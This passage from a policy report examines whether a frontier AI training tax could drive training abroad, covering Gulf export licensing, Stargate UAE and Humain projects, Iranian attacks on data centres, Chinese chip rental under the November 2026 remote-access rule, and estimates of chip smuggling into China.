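A developer may also face objections from its own government, because a frontier data centre contains valuable chips and the files of unreleased models. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out four risks:

- Spies or insiders could steal models or sabotage the site.
- The host government could use its own laws to demand data or change how the site operates.
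- The United States could come to depend on foreign sites, which would give their hosts influence over it.
- An enemy could attack the building, as Iran did when its drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

The paper argues that the United States should decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It is the first in a planned series, and it doesn't rank countries or estimate how likely each risk is. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google has large data centres abroad.

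Physical attack is much less of a concern in Canada or Norway than in the Gulf, but theft and foreign laws remain concerns even in close allies. If the US government responded by requiring guards, vetted staff and secure networks at foreign sites, this would probably cost little compared with the $8 billion a site needs. A ban on training the most advanced models abroad would stop relocation even to Canada, but Brookings does not call for one.

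Some accounts make the Brookings paper sound more certain than it is. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites it as noting that limits on building in the United States could push a meaningful share of capacity abroad. Brookings treats that as an open question and points out that the United States is still among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to new data centers.

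### Taxes and rules in the host countries

None of these countries appears to tax AI training or computing itself, and Senator Pocock's proposed levy in Australia is not law. France and the United Kingdom tax some digital services, but they tax revenue from local users, so training there would not increase what a developer owes under those taxes.

Ordinary electricity taxes can cost more than Virginia's new charge. Sweden ended its reduced rate for data centres in 2023, and the full rate of about 4 US cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $22 million to the reference run, or nearly 3% of its cost. In Brazil, import taxes on servers are a bigger problem, since computing equipment makes up 70% to 80% of the cost of an AI data centre. The government exempted data centres in September 2025, but only through a temporary measure that needed approval from Congress. CNAS (2025), a Washington think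 tank, has recommended an AI partnership with Brazil, which might also make chip licences easier to get.

The EU's AI Act requires safety tests and incident reports for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the reference run. The act covers any such model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained, so an American company that already sells its models in Europe would face few extra duties under the act if it moved its training to France.

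Copyright law depends much more on where training happens. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that let companies copy copyrighted works to train AI. The United Kingdom has had no such exception for commercial training, and Australia's government ruled one out in October 2025. A developer that trained on unlicensed books or news in Britain or Australia could face lawsuits that it would avoid in Japan. One large settlement could cost more than the developer saved in tax. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a US case over pirated books, about nine times what the 20% tax would cost on one reference run.

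## Could Gulf states take relocated training?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could probably host a frontier training run in 2027, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar might be able to a year or two later. Their governments have money and land, and they want the business. But almost every AI chip bound for the Gulf needs US government approval in some form, and Iranian drones damaged data centres there in March 2026. A developer that only wanted to escape a tax would usually take less risk in Canada or Finland, if it could find a site.

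### Who can receive chips

| Country | Recipients that need no licence | Numbers approved |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Government agencies, eight US companies and their subsidiaries, and two local companies until 6 April 2027 | No limit in the July 2026 rule |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Up to 35,000 for the state company Humain |
| Qatar | None | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | None | No comparable agreement known |

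BIS eased its export rules for the UAE on 10 July 2026 by moving it from country group D:4, where exports generally need licences, to A:5, a group of close partners. That move alone would have made the UAE about as open to chip exports as France. But in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS kept a licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE and exempted only a list of approved recipients.

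The list includes all UAE government agencies and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. The two local companies are G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm, and Core42, its cloud business.

Other buyers still need a licence because BIS trusts particular companies in the UAE more than it trusts the country as a whole. The UAE is a trading hub, and BIS mentions smuggling networks that might use its ports and airports to send chips elsewhere. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) explains that every final recipient and user of a chip has to be on the list, but the purchaser does not. An investment fund could therefore pay for a cluster that Oracle receives and runs.

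Anthropic is not on the list, so it would need a licence to put its own chips in Abu Dhabi. It could instead ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce has to decide such requests within 30 days, a short wait for a developer whose site is still under construction. Anthropic could also rent chips from Amazon or Google, since the cloud company would probably count as the user.

G42 and Core42 lose their approval automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. To keep it, they have to become US companies by then or apply like anyone else. The rule does not specify how they would qualify as US companies. A new American parent company might be enough, or BIS might insist on American control, which would be much harder for G42 because it is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of its president.

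The deadline may matter little for relocation. If OpenAI or Oracle receives the chips for a site that G42 has built, the transaction can rely on their approvals, which have no end date. The deadline matters more for expansion by rivals, since G42 develops its own models.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia is still in group D:4, so even American companies need a licence there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a recent Blackwell chip, to each of Humain and G42, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. With 35,000 of these chips, the reference run would take about 331 days.

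Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, some for sites in the United States. The approval covers about 6% of that number.

Qatar has a much larger allowance. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) confirmed the reported total of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), a Dow Jones report, gives the same figures.

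The department did not name the chips or the American companies. If all the chips are Blackwell-class, QAI could do the reference run in 116 days, and the American companies together could do it in 58. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the full 300,000 would need about 600 megawatts. The department has agreed to authorise exports up to these totals, so the licence requirement remains.

The Qatari agreement sets rules on physical and remote access to the chips and requires operators to check who their customers are, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department says its earlier agreements in the region have similar conditions. The requirement to check customers should be easy to meet when an American developer trains its own models, because the developer would be the only customer.

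### Stargate UAE

The UAE's flagship project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the US and UAE presidents unveiled in May 2025. Its first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first 200 megawatts should hold about 100,000 GB300s, enough to complete the reference run in 116 days.

This is the Gulf's closest match to the reference run, but it may not be running yet. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) gave 2026 as the expected opening date. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release from 17 November, still described the opening as due in 2026.

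The same release shows that the run would need more power in Abu Dhabi than the standard example allows. A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, and cooling and other losses add about 18% at a modern site in the UAE, so 116,000 chips need about 270 megawatts instead of 230.

IT Business Net puts the investment in the full gigawatt at up to $10 billion, while *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives $30 billion. The higher figure is more believable because a gigawatt with chips normally costs about $35 billion.

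OpenAI is therefore the American developer best placed to move training to the Gulf. It needs no licence and already has a role in the site. But it would need sole use of most of the first phase for four months. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described the finished cluster as a way to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to advanced models. Serving them would use some of the chips, though the load should be light at first.

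### Humain

Saudi Arabia has announced far more capacity than it has built. Its data centres had a total of 467 megawatts in operation in early 2026, according to ministry figures in IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026). That total covers more than 60 facilities, averaging less than 8 megawatts each, and includes ordinary cloud and telecoms sites. Humain alone plans 1,900 megawatts by 2030 and 6,600 by 2034.

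The table compares the main Gulf projects with the reference run. Chip counts are based on an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, except for Stargate UAE, where the count is the announced number.

| Project | Planned power (megawatts) | Latest reported status | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 | Due by the end of 2026 | 116 days |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 | Under construction | 23 days |
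| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | 500 | Announced in November 2025 | 46 days |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon, first phase | 100 | Under construction | 230 days |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 | Out to tender in October 2026 | 230 days |

By September, Humain and its partner DataVolt had begun building at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). They plan to reach 1,500 megawatts eventually. The cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement to take half of the first phase (Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*), which would leave too little for a frontier run. The contract for the Riyadh site covers 100 megawatts, with an option for another 100 (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

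Humain also has a smaller expansion under way with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists 14 megawatts of Blackwell chips, starting in the last quarter of 2026, and 70 megawatts of Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation. An unnamed US customer would get 50 of those 70 megawatts by June 2027, if the parties reach a final agreement.

The customer's share would be about 15,000 Rubin chips. Even if each did twice the work of a Blackwell chip, the reference run would take about thirteen months. The site might still be useful for smaller models or for part of the reinforcement-learning stage.

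The xAI project is the only Saudi one in the table that could hold a whole frontier run. It would be xAI's first large deployment outside the United States, and the partners expect it to help train future versions of Grok. They announced it when no training tax was expected, so its original capacity would not count as leakage. But once the site existed, xAI could move training there in response to a tax much faster than a competitor that still had to build one.

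Amazon has its own plan with Humain for up to 150,000 AI chips in Saudi Arabia, including Amazon's Trainium chips (Amazon, 2025). A Trainium2 has only about a quarter of the peak speed of a Blackwell chip, so how much training the site could do depends on the mix of chips.

Most of this is still at an early stage, as Humain's recent borrowing shows. In November it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The smaller loan pays for chips for about 25 megawatts, roughly a ninth of what the reference run needs. The larger one pays for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1,000 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

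### What the Gulf offers

Cheap energy, the attraction Gulf governments advertise most, would save little on a training run. Large industrial users in Saudi Arabia pay roughly 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, which would cut the cost of the reference run by less than 2%, about the same as in Quebec.

Having enough power matters more. The 1,500 megawatts of data centres that Saudi Arabia aims to have by 2030 would use only about 4% of the electricity its grid now delivers. The delay comes from connecting the sites to the grid. In the UAE, generation could become a problem too. Stargate UAE would use about 6% of the country's 2025 electricity if it ran at full load all year, and the full 5-gigawatt campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

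State capital may be the strongest financial attraction. A site for the reference run costs about $8 billion, and a sovereign wealth fund can wait longer than a bank for a return and may accept a lower one to build up a national industry. If a state-backed company offered a 10% discount on rent, the developer would save $83 million a run, half of what it would save by avoiding a 20% training tax. But even Gulf companies look for outside money. In September Humain was planning to raise $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

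A developer would save little from low corporate taxes by moving training to the Gulf. The UAE taxes corporate profits at 9%, or 15% for large multinationals, against a US federal rate of 21%. But a data centre that only trains models for its parent company earns little taxable profit. If an OpenAI subsidiary in Abu Dhabi charged its parent 5% above cost for the reference run, it would make about $40 million in profit, and the lower rate would save about $2 million. The main attraction for a developer facing a training tax would be that no Gulf state appears to tax training itself.

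Gulf governments can also approve sites without much public resistance. In the United States, 70% of people oppose an AI data centre in their area, according to a Gallup poll that AGSI cites. An Annenberg survey found that local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. A developer in the Gulf is unlikely to lose a project to a local ballot, though that doesn't make construction there fast.

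### The Iran conflict

In the war with the United States and Israel that began in February 2026, Iran attacked Gulf countries that host American forces. Its drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

A frontier training site would be an obvious target. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its purported location. The Straits Times reports that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack in the war.

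The UAE has responded by reconsidering the 5-gigawatt campus. Four of Reuters' sources said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering underground halls and air defences. Work on the first phase should continue with some extra protection, but G42 says the whole project is going ahead as planned.

Spreading the sites out wouldn't necessarily stop frontier training, because a developer could split a run between two or three large ones. It would be a bigger problem if the government built many sites of 30 or 40 megawatts. Air defences, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling would also raise costs, though nobody has published an estimate.

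In the earlier example, a developer saves about $125 million a run by moving abroad, or about $440 million a year if it does fourteen runs in four years. A yearly chance of roughly 5.5% of losing an $8 billion site would cancel that saving. The real threshold is probably lower, because war damage is hard to insure and replacement chips are scarce.

The developer could save its work by sending a full copy of the partly trained model to another country every few hours. Each transfer would take under an hour on a 100-gigabit line. But the developer would need other chips to continue training. If it had none and its next model came out six months late, the delay would cost $3 billion at the earlier assumption of $500 million a month.

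Renting moves part of this risk to the host. If a missile hit a G42 building full of G42's chips, G42 would lose the $8 billion and the developer would lose only time. State-backed landlords may be willing to take that risk, which private landlords in the region would find expensive.

### Security conditions and changes in Washington

American officials also worry about who else in the Gulf might gain access to chips or models. Fortune (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia has defence technology agreements with China, and that the Saudi oil company Aramco openly uses models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Aramco owns 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies. A future administration could easily cite these links as reasons to refuse a licence.

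The UAE has gone further to satisfy the US government. In return for chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres through Stargate, the venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. But BIS could withdraw the favourable terms as quickly as it granted them.

American policy has so far moved mostly in the Gulf's favour. Hancock reported on 18 November that turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had just resigned, raised concerns that Washington would slow chip approvals. Five days later, the Commerce Department announced the Qatari agreement, which was nearly nine times the size of Humain's approval, and Nvidia reinstated its chief executive.

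The administration is also sending American companies mixed signals. It agreed to allow 200,000 chips for American-run data centres in Qatar three days after President Trump threatened to tax companies that build abroad. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the threat as a risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Essaid (2026) suggests in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty in the United States could give Gulf technology companies an advantage. Both could be right, because Humain and QAI would not pay such a tax.

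Gulf states are still a long way from the frontier. Falcon 180B, released by an Abu Dhabi research institute in 2023, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half a per cent of the reference run. QAI will be allowed enough chips for a frontier run, but it will also need researchers who know how to carry one out.

### Could Washington make Gulf hosts match a training tax?

Gulf states depend on American approval for chips, so Washington could in principle ask them to tax training at the American rate. It would grant new licences, or places on the UAE's approved list, only if the host passed such a tax. The host would measure the training from data-centre records, and BIS would stop approving chips if the host repealed the tax or failed to collect it.

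A matching tax would remove the tax reason for moving to the Gulf. The developer would owe the same $165 million on the reference run in Abu Dhabi as in Texas. The host would keep the money, which makes asking it to adopt the tax an easier request than most. The host would lose some business from developers that came only to avoid tax, but it would lose much more if its data centres couldn't get new chips.

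Gulf companies cannot escape American pressure by switching to another American supplier. Humain has a deal with AMD for 500 megawatts of chips and another with Qualcomm for 200, but it needs American approval for those too. Washington's power would also last, because a host that stopped receiving chips would fall behind within a year or two, even if it kept the chips it had.

The timing differs by country. G42's April deadline gives Washington an early chance to add conditions. Humain needs new approval for any chips beyond its 35,000. Qatar has a commitment through 2028, so its government could reasonably complain if Washington added a tax condition before then.

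The main objection is that Washington has been using its control over chips to get other things. BIS justified the July rule partly by citing the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the rule as a reward for military aid. The Commerce Department linked Qatar's chips to a 2025 economic pact worth at least $1.2 trillion. No Gulf agreement is known to include a condition on taxing AI.

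This history shows that Gulf governments will change their policies to get chips, as the UAE did when it cut its AI ties with China. But they also have things that Washington wants, including military bases and investment. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* that the UAE is increasingly important to American strategy towards Iran. An administration that needed Emirati help in a war would be unlikely to hold up chips over a training tax, particularly if it also wanted the sales.

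A host country could also enact the tax and quietly give the money back. If the UAE collected $165 million on a training run and G42 then cut the developer's rent by the same amount, the developer would pay no more than before. Where the ruling family or a state fund controls the landlord, such a discount would be easy to arrange and hard for American officials to distinguish from an ordinary business deal.

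Even an honest matching tax in the Gulf states would cover only training done there. A developer could still move its training to Canada or Norway, where it needs no export licence for the chips. If Congress taxed American developers' training worldwide, it would need Gulf governments' help only to tax foreign developers such as Humain and QAI. G42 might fall under the American tax anyway if it became a US company to keep its chips.

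## Can barred developers rent or smuggle enough chips?

By the middle estimates, Chinese developers have rented and smuggled enough American chips for four or five reference runs. But those chips are spread across many sites and owners, and no public evidence shows that anyone has gathered enough smuggled chips at one site for a frontier run. Renting became much harder in November 2026, when BIS began requiring a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that rents more than a few hundred of them to Chinese companies.

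### What Chinese companies rented

Until November, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reports that BIS did not count renting out computing power as an export, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Alibaba, while a nearby Alibaba subsidiary needed a licence to buy the same chips. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that Beijing criticised BIS for spelling out the rule on subsidiaries, although lawyers saw the guidance mainly as a clarification.

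In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) relayed this account from the Wall Street Journal. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several larger arrangements. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a common type of Blackwell chip. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. A data-centre executive in Singapore told TechSpot that renting was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware while staying within the rules.

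Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent, because cloud companies don't publish it. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper figure, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those that nobody could rent, such as chips that American AI developers already use. The lower figure comes from reports of actual rentals, and she thinks it is probably close to the truth.

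ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts rented chips as part of China's computing power. King cites a ChinaTalk simulation's estimate of about one million H100-equivalents, which would raise China's available computing power by at least 80%. The reference run needs about 290,000, so even King's lower figure would be enough for two runs at once if one developer had all the chips in one place.

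### The limit on remote access

Under the November rule, chip supplies to a data centre need a licence if it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with Chinese parents. The limit also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes. It appears to apply to all such customers of a data centre combined, so two Chinese companies could not each rent up to the limit in the same building.

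The limit equals about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each, or about 330 B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each. It allows exactly 300 of the slightly faster Blackwell chip in the reference run. Nvidia sells that version in racks of 72, so four racks are just under the limit and five exceed it.

| | Chips | Total TPP | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | 300 Blackwells | 12 million | 106 years |
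| INF Tech's rental | 2,300 Blackwells | about 92 million | 14 years |
| Tencent's rental | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 2.4 years |
| The reference run | 116,000 Blackwells | 4.6 billion | 100 days |

Tencent's rental was 45 times the limit but still far too small to train a frontier model, so the limit applies to rentals well below the size needed for frontier training. Tan notes that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt an existing frontier model but not to train a new one.

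The limit still allows useful work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which are as fast as H100s at 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster at the limit could do the same training in about five months.

BIS still does not treat renting as an export. It regulates chip shipments to the data centre instead, and a supplier needs a licence if it knows the data centre will exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster explain that the requirement also applies to later resales and changes of use. If a Thai company bought chips for local customers and then decided to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance, it would need a licence even though the original seller had done nothing wrong.

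*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. These systems use many chips. A company such as ByteDance could perhaps run more of its recommendations abroad and use the chips this frees at home for training. That would help only if the chips at home were good enough and close enough together.

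### Linked data centres and existing contracts

A Chinese developer might try to rent just under the limit at many data centres and link them. It would need about 390 for the reference run. But the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system, and sites training one model together would very probably meet that definition. Even if they didn't, the run would be interrupted constantly unless the developer designed it to continue without the missing sites. If each site worked 98% of the time, all 390 would be working at once for less than an hour in 100 days.

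Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS warns that those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants new American chips therefore has to get a licence or reduce its Chinese business. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity in contracts of five to seven years, so the choice is expensive for many operators.

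An operator might keep its Chinese customers and do without new American chips. Its existing chips would keep working, but they would soon be too few for frontier training. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a cluster that can complete today's largest run in 100 days would need 500 days for the largest run a year from now.

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals legally contestable. It also advises companies to consider commenting on the rule's limit and on how BIS adds up linked sites, both of which BIS could still change after the comment period ends in January.

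### The Remote Access Security Act

Chinese companies can probably still rent chips inside the United States. A sale to an American data centre is not an export, so the November rule does not apply to it. Tan thinks some Chinese companies already rent there, but says most would rather use other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. He warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would push Chinese customers towards American data centres.

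The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate those rentals. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate version is S. 3519 (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new one does not appear to have passed the Senate by 5 December, and it is not among the three chip bills that McGuire expected Congress to pass by the end of the year.

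The act would treat remote access to a controlled chip as an export, but it would not ban anything by itself. BIS would have to write rules under the new power. Cloud companies would then have to check who their customers were, and could face civil or criminal penalties.

Tan gives several arguments against such rules. Renting lets American agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, and the threat of cutting them off may be more useful than doing it, since the United States can do it only once. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Strict checks might also lead Southeast Asian data centres to buy Chinese chips. The case for the act is that forbidding China to buy a chip makes little sense if it can use the same chip over the internet.

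Chinese developers who rent chips inside the United States would owe a US training tax, so renting there would not let them escape it. If the November rule moves some Chinese training from Malaysia to Virginia, it enlarges the tax base. Banning them from renting in Virginia as well would leave them with only chips that the United States cannot tax.

### How many chips smugglers have brought to China

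The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. At the middle estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

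Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares this with two newer estimates, one by ChinaTalk and one of its own. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS's figure | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

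The yearly figures don't add up exactly to the totals because they are medians. Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it assumes a newer mix of chips, with Blackwells making up about half of the 2025 total.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000. The second counts sellers in China, much as CNAS did, and gives about 700,000.

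Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China depend most on the share that goes undetected, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips are detected, with a median of 25%, a figure it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at 80% detection and 2 million at 10%.

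The three estimates are also less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took several assumptions about Chinese sellers from CNAS too.

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips would explain the gap. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, that is roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, though, because two countries' trade figures often differ for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

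Documented cases are much smaller. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that reached China or Hong Kong through other Asian countries. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the true volume, since they include only chips named in the records.

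Smuggling seems to have grown when the legal supply shrank. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reports $1 billion in smuggled chips for the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. "There's no shortage," one distributor in China told the newspaper. No comparable estimate for 2026 has appeared. Licensed sales of the H200 could have reduced the demand for smuggled chips, but Nvidia has since stopped those sales.

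### The largest cases

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. The Justice Department has charged several of its employees with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and it suggests that most of the others did too. No court has yet tested these allegations, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

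Prosecutors have had more success in smaller cases. A plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China, about 0.6% of the number of chips in the reference run. Most of the other cases on Epoch AI's list involve fewer than 6,000 chips.

Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's known smuggling cases, so the total would fall sharply if either allegation turned out to be wrong.

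### Megaspeed and the December hearing

Megaspeed ended 2023 with only $5.7 million in cash, but it later received billions of dollars in financing, and Alibaba agreed to become its main customer, according to McGuire. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. McGuire points out that a new Singapore company became its owner in November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its restrictions on companies with Chinese parents. Sellers could then treat Megaspeed as Singaporean and ship to it without a licence.

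Renting chips to Alibaba was lawful at the time. Smuggling is suspected mainly because Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China or been in storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

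Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. McGuire says Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, an American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. The US government did not blacklist Megaspeed until 24 November 2026.

By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job over the affair. He had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he gave her no confidential information and does not believe she was a spy.

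At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said they came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating.

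Huang's account of the inspections gives some support to both sides. He said chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before being installed, which could explain some of the difference between the counts. But he also said Nvidia stopped sales because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors look in all the boxes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying when he said earlier that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion, and that he denied lying.

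The hearing did not establish how many chips went to China. McGuire, who considers that the most important question, calls Huang's answers evasive and says the hearings pointed to at least a massive compliance failure. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed. A department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, orders Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter, so more information may become public.

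### Could smuggled chips do one large run?

A developer would have to gather a large share of all smuggled chips. The reference run needs 290,000 H100-equivalents, which is 44% of Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The share would be 18% at the top of Epoch AI's range and 100% at the bottom.

Most of the trade seems too fragmented for that. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. At 300 H100s an order, the reference run would take nearly a thousand orders. A rich buyer could still collect chips from many sellers over a year or two, or arrange its own supply. Epoch AI assumes about 18% of smuggled chips bypass the open market in this way, and journalists are less likely to find out about those.

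Barred developers could easily get enough chips for smaller runs. A run of 10^26 operations, a tenth of the size, needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 4% of the middle estimate. Frontier training runs were about this size in early 2025, when Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations.

Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell chips are harder to smuggle than the usual eight-chip servers because they are heavy and liquid-cooled. The racks connect the chips so closely that they can work almost like one large processor. A developer can still train a frontier model on eight-chip servers, as xAI did on its first 100,000 H100s in Memphis. But it needs a very good network between the servers, and mixing chip types would slow training because faster chips have to wait for slower ones.

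Repairs are a fairly small obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a run on 116,000 chips would have about 29 failures a day. If one in ten required a new chip, the developer would need about 290 spares over 100 days, equal to a quarter of a per cent of the chips in the run. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were already repairing banned Nvidia chips.

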